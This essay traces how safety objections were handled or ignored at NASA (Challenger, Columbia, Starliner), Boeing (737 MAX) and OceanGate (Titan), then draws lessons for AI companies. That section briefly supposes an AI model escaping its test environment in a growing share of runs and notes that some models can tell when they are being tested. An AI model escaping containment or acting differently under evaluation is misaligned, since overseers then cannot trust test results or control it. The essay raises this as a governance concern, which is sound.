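Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings at each joint was meant to stop hot gas from leaking through. The joint flexed at ignition, and the rings had to move fast enough to keep it closed, but cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

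The coldest launch before Challenger's last was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C). When Boisjoly inspected the boosters afterwards, he found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had got past the first one. Later that year he warned in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that unless a dedicated team fixed the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

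On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18 °F (−8 °C) overnight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, reconstructs the next few hours mostly from testimony. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the site, asked the engineers in Utah to work out a safe launch temperature. He told them this should be an engineering decision, not a program management one.

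Thiokol first raised the problem at 5:45 p.m., in a telephone call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had only raised some questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager one level up, but Reinartz decided not to.

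People at three sites joined a second call at about 8:45 p.m., and the engineers went through their charts. Boisjoly's tests suggested that the backup ring could seal the joint during the first 170 milliseconds of ignition but was much less likely to do so later. He feared that cold would slow the first ring enough to use up that time. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the forecast was "away from goodness" compared with their data. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that far more had got past on the colder flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees.

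A better chart might have helped the engineers argue against launching Challenger. All four earlier flights with O-rings at 63 degrees or below had heat damage to the seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, later argued that a simple plot of damage against temperature would have made the danger obvious. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and assumed they had data that was not available to them the night before the launch.

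George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said Thiokol's recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one. People with him in Florida remembered him asking, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words, but only to argue that such a restrictive rule needed careful thought.

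Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room in Utah, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, went over to the managers to sketch the joint again, and stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Boisjoly tried once more with his photographs. By his account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that O-rings had sealed in tests even with an eighth of an inch cut out of them, and that the backup ring would hold if the first one didn't.

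The Commission asked Lund why he had changed his mind in under an hour. He said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly described the same reversal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail in the cold, because five of the joints on Challenger's boosters did not fail. The engineers had good evidence that the launch was more dangerous than earlier ones, which was a strong reason to wait but could not prove that there would be a disaster.

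When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already given his view and accepted that managers were entitled to decide. The NASA managers had not heard the private discussion, so they did not know that he and Thompson had kept objecting. Hardy had taken McDonald's remark that the backup ring would be in position to seal as support for the launch. But McDonald, who was in Florida, kept arguing for a delay and said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. The managers there told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

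At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said this was because his level of management had resolved the matter and the launch broke no existing rule. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that NASA would not have launched below 53 degrees with that information, though hindsight may have influenced his answer. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning.

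The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, but McDonald testified at the commission's hearings that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Much of this disagreement may be about wording, since Thiokol would hardly have needed an instruction to reconsider after NASA, its main customer, called its advice appalling.

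### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

NASA had known for years that the seals did not work as designed. Since 1982 it had classified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after a flight returned with damage to a backup ring, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Reviewing the records, Aldrich found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight did not track it.

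All this can look like managers knowingly gambling with astronauts' lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in the archives and interviews, and rejected that reading in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She proposed instead what she called the normalization of deviance. "Deviance" here means a departure from how the hardware should perform, and people normalize it when they gradually come to treat it as acceptable. Vaughan found the same sequence again and again in the history of the boosters:

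1. Engineers see a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk has gone up.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When a shuttle came back safely despite O-ring erosion, NASA treated the flight as evidence for accepting the same damage next time, or slightly more. Each decision looked careful to the people making it because they had analyzed the problem and followed the procedure. But over several years, they went from a design that allowed no erosion to accepting quite a lot of it.

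Boisjoly's testimony supports this. One of his charts that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly with the existing seals, and he called part of it his "comfort basis" for doing so in normal conditions. So the most determined dissenter had also accepted the damaged seals, and objected only to launching at temperatures they had no data for. His case also looked weak by the standards of NASA's engineering culture, because he had no numbers for the effect he feared.

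The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If managers knowingly gambled, an organization should remove them and punish later managers who do the same. If a whole group slowly lost sight of the original limit, new managers would probably lose sight of it too, and the organization needs people outside the group who can ask why it accepted the earlier damage.

Vaughan's theory seems to explain the years before the launch better than the last few hours. Lund thought launching was unwise until an important customer reacted badly, which looks like ordinary commercial pressure. Vaughan did not deny that pressure existed, but argued that schedules and costs were so much a part of daily work that people no longer noticed them influencing their judgment. This may be true, but it is hard to test because people can't report a pressure they don't notice.

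### Columbia's missing photographs

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The original design requirements allowed no such strikes, but foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the same normalization that Vaughan had described. Vaughan worked with the Board on its comparison of the two accidents.

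Engineers found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. US military satellites or telescopes might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit. The Board identified three separate requests for such images:

- Bob Page, who led the group analyzing the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site.
- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston.
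- Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department informally, and on January 22 the military began looking into what it could do. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the images. She asked several managers, none of whom named the Debris Assessment Team, and she did not ask the team herself. NASA withdrew the request that same day. After the accident, Ham said she had looked for the source of the request but could not find it.

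Rocha had sent the request for pictures through the engineering department, where he worked, but the shuttle program controlled the mission. The Board found that program managers therefore saw the request as something engineers would like to have and not as an operational need. The team heard back that it had not shown a mandatory need for pictures. But the engineers could not show that need without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find out. The Board compared this to Challenger, because engineers again had to prove that a situation was unsafe.

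In an angry email, Rocha called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminded readers of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it to management because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Although he was a senior engineer and thought lives were at stake, he followed the unspoken rule against going over the boss's head that Detert and Edmondson describe.

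The team went ahead without images. It used a computer model that engineers had calibrated on much smaller debris. The last line of a crowded slide in the team's presentation estimated the foam's volume at 640 times that of the test pieces. At the mission management meeting on January 24, a manager summarized the team's work as showing no danger to the flight, and the group moved on without examining how uncertain the analysis was. Rocha was there but said nothing, and later told ABC News that he had felt too far below Ham in the organization to speak up.

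Ham had said at an earlier meeting that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight, and this belief made pictures seem pointless. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1. NASA engineers working for the Board later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been very difficult but feasible if managers had discovered the hole early enough.

NASA's safety staff also knew about the requests. One headquarters safety manager discussed them with several senior officials, but nobody acted. The shuttle program paid for much of the safety organization's work, and the Board doubted that people who depended on the program for funding could challenge it.

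### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, a line of engineers separate from project management. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be in charge of technical standards, including safety requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. Under these rules, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on the boosters he managed, and his project could not have decided for itself that O-ring erosion was normal.

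In NASA's first version, in 2005, the chief engineer gave individual specialists warrants to approve or refuse departures from technical requirements in their fields. NASA soon replaced this with its current arrangement, which has two lines of authority under the Administrator, who runs the agency. Program managers control the work, budget and schedule. Technical authorities answer to the chief engineer, the chief of safety or the chief medical officer. These three officials delegate their powers, largely through the directors of NASA's regional centers, to people who work alongside each program but whom the program neither appoints nor pays. Center directors also want work for their centers, so this arrangement is somewhat less independent than the Board's proposal.

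A program manager needs the relevant authority's approval to depart from a technical requirement and its formal agreement to accept a remaining safety risk. When human life is at risk, the people who will bear that risk, or their representative, must also consent.

Any team member can also use NASA's formal dissent procedure. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. The dissenter and the manager then jointly write down the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what they recommend. This document goes to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal level by level as far as the Administrator. Management must record its decision and report it to the dissenter.

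The joint document addresses a failure that occurred before both accidents, when concerns were softened as they were passed up to senior managers. At 5 a.m. on the day of the Challenger launch, Marshall's director heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had resolved it. Boisjoly would have written something quite different. A dissent is much harder to soften in this way when the dissenter has approved the wording.

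NASA also founded the Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to provide second opinions. It has its own funding from headquarters and recruits specialists from across the agency, industry and universities to run tests and analyses. Any employee can ask it, anonymously or by name, to look at a problem. It cannot stop a launch, but it gives a worried engineer somewhere to get evidence, which Boisjoly badly needed. He said on the teleconference that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings spring back.

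The new system faced an early test in 2006, when the chief engineer and the safety chief voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their reasons and decided to launch, arguing that the main danger was to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted this and did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. Technical authority still leaves the final decision to the head of the agency. But the objection had reached the person with the power to decide, and he had answered it, which had not happened before either accident.

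### Starliner in 2024

By 2024 NASA was buying flights to the space station from private companies. In 2014 it had awarded contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other was delayed or grounded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner carried its first two, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on June 5, 2024.

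Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward or steer properly. Controllers recovered four of them and the capsule docked. Engineers spent the summer trying to work out whether it could bring the astronauts home. On August 24, NASA decided to fly it back empty, and the capsule returned in September. Wilmore and Williams, whose mission was planned to last eight to 14 days, came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

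At first this looked like a success for the reforms. That August, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was "hyper-focused" on fighting organizational silence and that hearing everyone out might slow the decision, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* Officials described the eventual decision as unanimous. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fatal fire in 1967, commended NASA's handling of the mission in its report for 2024, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

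NASA's own investigation report, released in February 2026, was much more critical. The report is 312 pages long, and its organizational findings draw on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one called them "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Engineers were describing the same reversal of the burden of proof as in the Challenger case 38 years earlier.

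In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), Michael Roberto, a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident with Amy Edmondson, quotes a long passage on dissent from the report. The investigators write that leaders of Boeing and of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office in charge of these flights, consistently signaled that they were ready to accept the risk and undock. Many people thought this was premature. Some saw the leaders' optimistic presentation of data as lobbying, and one interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, engineers also complained that colleagues had dismissed questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope" without making sure that anyone answered them.

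The technical authorities were among those who felt undervalued or ignored. Getting more data analysis done before the final decision about the crew required what the report calls "governance intervention." Their independence helped, since the analysis happened and the astronauts stayed on the station, but it did not get them a fair hearing in ordinary meetings with people who seemed to have made up their minds.

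The formal dissent procedure also has a gap here, because it begins with a decision and engineers who give up before then never reach the stage where they could use it. When rumors of formal dissents spread in August 2024, officials replied that there was no consensus yet about what to do with Starliner, and so nothing to dissent from. That was consistent with the procedure, but the investigators found that people had already fallen silent because the program's leaders appeared to have taken a position before hearing every view. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

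Pressure to keep the Starliner program going appears throughout the findings. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman summarized them in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), which NASA Watch published. He wrote that NASA's wish to keep two different crew spacecraft had influenced discussions of risk. Witnesses routinely said they believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. There had been more than 30 scheduled launch attempts. According to The Space Review, the launch had been officially less than six months away for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. People working under near-constant deadlines must have found it hard to avoid the need for closure that Kruglanski and Webster studied under a single deadline.

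Starliner also had a history of problems that had come to be treated as normal. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat beyond their approved limits. Isaacman wrote that investigators of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then agreed to fly astronauts without resolving the overheating problem.

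NASA did not at first declare a mishap after Starliner's crewed flight, which would have required an independent investigation. Isaacman attributed this partly to concern for Starliner's reputation, and the Commercial Crew Program initially investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a member of the safety panel, said that declaring a mishap or close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide how the crew came home. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Costs were about 100 times the $2 million threshold. Isaacman stressed that he was not comparing the flight to the loss of Challenger or Columbia.

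This account warrants caution. People remember a bitter argument differently once they know how it ended. Steve Stich, who managed the program, had described the final discussions in 2024 as tense but not a "yelling screaming kind of meeting". Isaacman was also judging decisions made under his predecessor, and he had flown to space twice on SpaceX's competing capsule. But the investigators had finished the report before he took office. They also found that crew safety had been the primary focus of discussion throughout. Boeing did not dispute the findings and said it had already made cultural changes in line with them.

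NASA's decision to bring Starliner home empty turned out to be wise. A different thruster failed during the descent, and investigators concluded that losing its one remaining backup would have killed a crew. Unlike their predecessors in 1986, NASA's managers had weeks to argue instead of one evening, and they had another spacecraft to bring the astronauts home. Some interviewees thought that managers who had learned their jobs on the shuttle program were slow to appreciate that they had another option, because shuttle crews had rarely had any alternative to accepting the risk of return.

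It is too soon to know whether NASA's latest changes will work. In June 2026 the safety panel reported that NASA had clarified roles during missions and that leaders had changed at both NASA and Boeing, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). The next flight, without a crew, still had no firm date. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel's report for 2025 said that technical authority needs consistent standards, adequate resources, lasting support from leaders, and independence from cost and schedule pressure. The panel doubted that NASA could maintain these conditions while losing staff. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will shrink the agency's workforce to its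 smallest size since 1960.

### What carries over to AI companies

The reversed burden of proof applies most directly to AI companies. A researcher with a strange result from a late test is much like Boisjoly, who had evidence that something was wrong but no number for how dangerous it was. Before anyone is tired or a launch date is near, a company can decide that an unexplained result of a certain kind holds the release until someone explains it. AI researchers will also face Mulloy's complaint about a new rule on the eve of launch. A company's safety framework lists the dangers people foresaw when they wrote it, so a researcher who finds another one will seem to be inventing a requirement at the last minute.

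AI companies are also at risk of normalizing anomalies. Suppose a model escapes its test environment in 1.5% of runs, the company releases it, and nothing terrible happens. If the next model escapes in 3% of runs, the company can easily use the first figure to justify accepting the second. The team that wants to ship the model should not be the one to decide whether this is an anomaly. A company could give that decision, and the power to approve exceptions to its safety framework, to staff whose budget and promotions do not depend on the product. NASA's experience suggests that this would help, but that a chief executive who has visibly made up his mind could still silence many of these staff.

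Other parts of NASA's system depend on NASA being a public agency. A presidential commission could question Mulloy and Lund in public about what they had said on the telephone, and NASA published most of its own report on Starliner. NASA managers know that their decisions may be examined in public. A private company can investigate a disputed release itself and decide how much to publish, unless a law or a court requires more.

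NASA's engineers also understood the physics far better than anyone understands advanced AI. They could chill an O-ring and measure its response, or fire a thruster on the ground until it overheated. AI researchers can run a model thousands of times, but they have no agreed theory of how its behavior in tests relates to its behavior elsewhere, and some models can tell when they are being tested. It is therefore less reasonable to ask an objector for proof. Bad objections are also harder to refute, so a company that stopped for every unexplained result might never release anything. Someone has to decide which results are serious enough to justify stopping, and NASA's engineers could usually settle more of that question by experiment.

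Each shuttle launched at a known time, after a meeting where a manager could ask whether anyone disagreed. Developing an AI model involves no single moment like that, and a dissent procedure tied only to public release would come too late for dangers that begin during training or internal use. An AI company would need several such decision points, perhaps before a large training run, before wide internal use and before release, and staff would need a chance to object at each one before managers have settled on an answer.

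NASA's rule about consent is the hardest for AI companies to copy. Wilmore and Williams knew Starliner was a test vehicle, and while aboard the space station they could press for more data and testing. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm don't work for the company and will never hear that anyone there argued about its safety.

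## Safety objections at Boeing and OceanGate

Commercial pressure reached NASA's engineers largely through contractors and schedules. At Boeing and OceanGate, the employees who objected worked for the company that needed the sale. Boeing is one of the world's two big airliner makers, and its regulator has an office devoted to overseeing it. OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, had a few dozen staff and avoided almost all regulatory oversight of its submersible.

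### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so it delegates some of this work, which Congress has allowed since the 1920s. In delegated certification, an employee of the manufacturer approves a design or witnesses a test on the FAA's behalf, and must decide as the FAA would. Boeing called these employees authorized representatives.

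The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Rules it adopted in 2005 allowed it to authorize a whole company instead, which then chose and managed its own representatives. Boeing received this authority in 2009. Its representatives then communicated with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency.

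According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. Only 24 of those staff were engineers, or about one for every 60 representatives. Boeing paid and supervised the representatives. An engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, a check that the new system lacked.

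Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while it was seeking certification of the 737 MAX. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When the committee asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the survey, he pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure. That is a good result for Boeing's training, but people can understand how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

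Only about a third of the representatives responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else had felt any pressure, the 39% who reported it would still be about 200 people, or more than one in eight of all representatives.

The FAA's own safety staff had similar doubts. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and 71% of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety.

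### What happened to objections about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an airliner first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus model and to spare airlines the cost of retraining their 737 pilots in simulators. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

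Boeing staff had raised parts of this problem years earlier:

- In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed that could be compared with the sensors' readings. Boeing's 787 already had it. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training.
- In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and the plane entered service with MCAS still relying on one sensor.
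- In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations of MCAS, a representative asked whether airline pilots could cope. Boeing reviewed the question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

The representatives who asked about MCAS did not report their questions to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and none of them told the FAA about it. No rule specifically required the representatives to report any of this.

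"No real requirement violation" is a reasonable answer to a claim that a design breaks a rule, but the representative had asked whether pilots could control the plane. That was a safety objection, and Boeing's process was built mainly to handle misconduct complaints. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA team drafted a review of what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS and found that it complied with the regulations.

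The committee also accused Boeing of playing down MCAS to regulators. At a meeting in 2013, staff worried that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to a plan to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyers replied that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The minutes show that the team kept the name for internal use and chose the other description for external use.

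Ed Pierson objected to conditions at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. He was a retired naval officer and a senior manager at the plant. In June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, and wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Workers were exhausted, parts were late and unfinished planes were piling up. Pierson wanted Boeing to pause production. Campbell met him five weeks later. By Pierson's account, he told Campbell that the military would stop work over problems like these, and Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

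Pierson retired that August. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Muilenburg, and one of Boeing's lawyers discussed his concerns with him. In February 2019 he wrote to every board member, and he says none answered. The second crash came 19 days after that letter. The FAA interviewed him only after members of Congress from both parties pressed it to at a public hearing. Muilenburg told the committee that Boeing had reviewed Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him, but Pierson denies hearing back. Both men agree that Boeing did not slow production when he asked.

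Pierson did not predict the crashes, and he had not known about the flaws in MCAS. The House committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either accident. His warning better fits an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Renton had failed to put back four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. This accident is also only partial support for his warning, because nobody died and the plane was built five years after he had left.

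Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason for caution about the report's conclusions on blame. But the survey, the minutes and many of the emails are Boeing's own documents, so it is hard to dispute that people raised these concerns.

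### What Boeing has changed

Boeing opened an online reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, moved the organization that manages its representatives away from the design engineers in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson for them in 2022. In 2020 Congress banned supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a representative's work for the FAA. The same law ordered an expert review, which appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews.

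The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganization had made retaliation harder but not impossible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Some representatives described changes to their assignments that they had not requested. Boeing could also ask a manager who set people's pay to investigate a safety report from within the manager's own chain of command. Many employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded or resolved what they heard. People who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

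Even a representative who resisted all pressure from a supervisor could be overruled by more senior people. FAA staff told the panel of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's own representatives, without consulting either group.

The panel also calculated how much safety counted in executives' bonuses. The 2022 payout was 116% of target. Product safety contributed 5 of those 116 percentage points, or about 4% of the bonus, because it made up a third of a component weighted at 15%. Boeing has since given safety and quality much more weight, and for 2024 it based 60% of the annual bonus score in its airliner division on them.

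The FAA agreed with all 53 of the review panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). It has also begun to hand work back to Boeing. FAA inspectors had made the final safety checks before delivery on each new MAX since 2019 and each new 787 since 2022. Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026) reports that Boeing and FAA inspectors began taking weekly turns in September 2025. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume all of these checks. It had also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47. The FAA had imposed that limit after the door panel blew off.

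Alternating weeks was a sensible test, because both sets of inspectors were checking the same kinds of plane. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them with its own, and may have been more careful than usual. Because the comparison covered finished aircraft, it is weak evidence of whether an engineer can now object to a new system while Boeing is still designing it, which is when someone needed to object to MCAS.

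Regulators certified the two remaining MAX models in August and October 2026. Legislation that followed the crashes had made the process much longer for the smaller model, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). Boeing (2026) lists an enhanced angle-of-attack system among the larger model's safety improvements.

### David Lochridge and the Titan

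Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate in 2009 and ran it. Its submersible, Titan, had a hull made partly of carbon fiber, which is light and strong but had little record of surviving repeated deep dives. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded on its way to the Titanic, killing Rush and the four others aboard. A Marine Board of Investigation published its findings and 17 safety recommendations in August 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

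David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, was OceanGate's director of marine operations. In January 2018, as engineers prepared to hand the Titan submersible over to his team, chief executive Stockton Rush asked him to inspect it. In his report, Lochridge said he was putting his concerns in writing because colleagues had dismissed them in conversation. Nobody had scanned the hull for hidden gaps or separated layers, although samples of the material had visible flaws. The manufacturer had rated the viewing window for much shallower water than Titan would dive in. OceanGate was relying on microphones to detect a failing hull, and Lochridge later argued in court that they might give only milliseconds of warning.

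Rush and other managers met him the next day. According to a transcript that the Marine Board released, Rush told him that he didn't want anyone in the company who was uncomfortable with what it was doing. OceanGate then dismissed him.

Lochridge filed a retaliation complaint with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under a law that protects seamen who report dangers. That summer OceanGate sued him for disclosing confidential information. The company said that he was not an engineer, that it had not hired him to do engineering work on Titan, and that he had refused to accept the lead engineer's explanations. Lochridge countersued for wrongful dismissal. They settled in November 2018, and he withdrew his OSHA complaint before the agency decided it.

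Lochridge told the Marine Board in 2024 that the tragedy might not have happened if OSHA had properly investigated his concerns. OSHA answered that its job was to protect him from retaliation, and that it had promptly referred his safety allegations to the Coast Guard. Titan kept diving after the referral. The Board called the whistleblower process ineffective and said OSHA's slow handling of the case was a missed chance for the government to step in early. Lochridge at least had a statute that covered his job, which many AI employees lack.

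He was right about how OceanGate worked, but he did not predict the exact failure. The company found a crack in the hull he had inspected and replaced that hull before Titan carried passengers to the Titanic. The second hull failed. The Jerusalem Post reported that Titan repeatedly dived to about 3,800 meters with a window rated for 650, but investigators traced the implosion to the hull, not the window. OceanGate's habit of skipping tests that would have revealed a defect connects his report to the accident. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan came up from a dive, and sensors on the hull read differently afterwards. The company kept diving without ever properly analyzing that change.

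By then few people at OceanGate could stop it. The Board found that the company had used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. Tony Nissen, the engineering director, had argued against Lochridge in 2018. He testified that OceanGate fired him the following year after he refused to approve dives to the Titanic. Investigators also described a culture of "downplaying, ignoring and even falsifying" safety information, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*. A spokesperson for OceanGate, which has closed, offered condolences and said the company had cooperated fully.

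### Innovation as an answer to objections

When Rob McCallum, who leads deep-sea expeditions, urged Rush in 2018 to have an outside agency certify Titan, Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry using safety to stop innovation. He called warnings that he would kill someone "a serious personal insult". In 2019 OceanGate argued in a blog post that bringing outsiders up to speed on every new idea was "anathema to rapid innovation".

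Antonella Wilby, an engineering contractor on OceanGate's 2022 expedition, criticized how the crew tracked Titan's position. She testified that a manager told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset". That manager, Amber Bay, told the Board that OceanGate had felt some urgency to deliver what it had promised its customers but would not have made risky dives to do so.

Rush's appeal to innovation had some merit, because people write technical standards for materials they understand, and anyone who tries a new material will have to depart from some of them. Even Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Marine Board, called for "clear options for operators exploring new concepts" as well as firmer oversight. Innovation would have been a fair answer if Lochridge had complained only that carbon fiber was unusual, but he also complained that nobody had scanned the hull, and Rush's argument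 didn't address that. A company can use this argument equally well against any objection, just as it can use the argument about less careful rivals.

Rush scorned the industry but also relied on its reputation, claiming that Boeing and NASA had helped design and test Titan. Investigators found that no such partnerships existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds 'glaring disparities' in safety protocols*.

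### Diluted independence and unchecked authority

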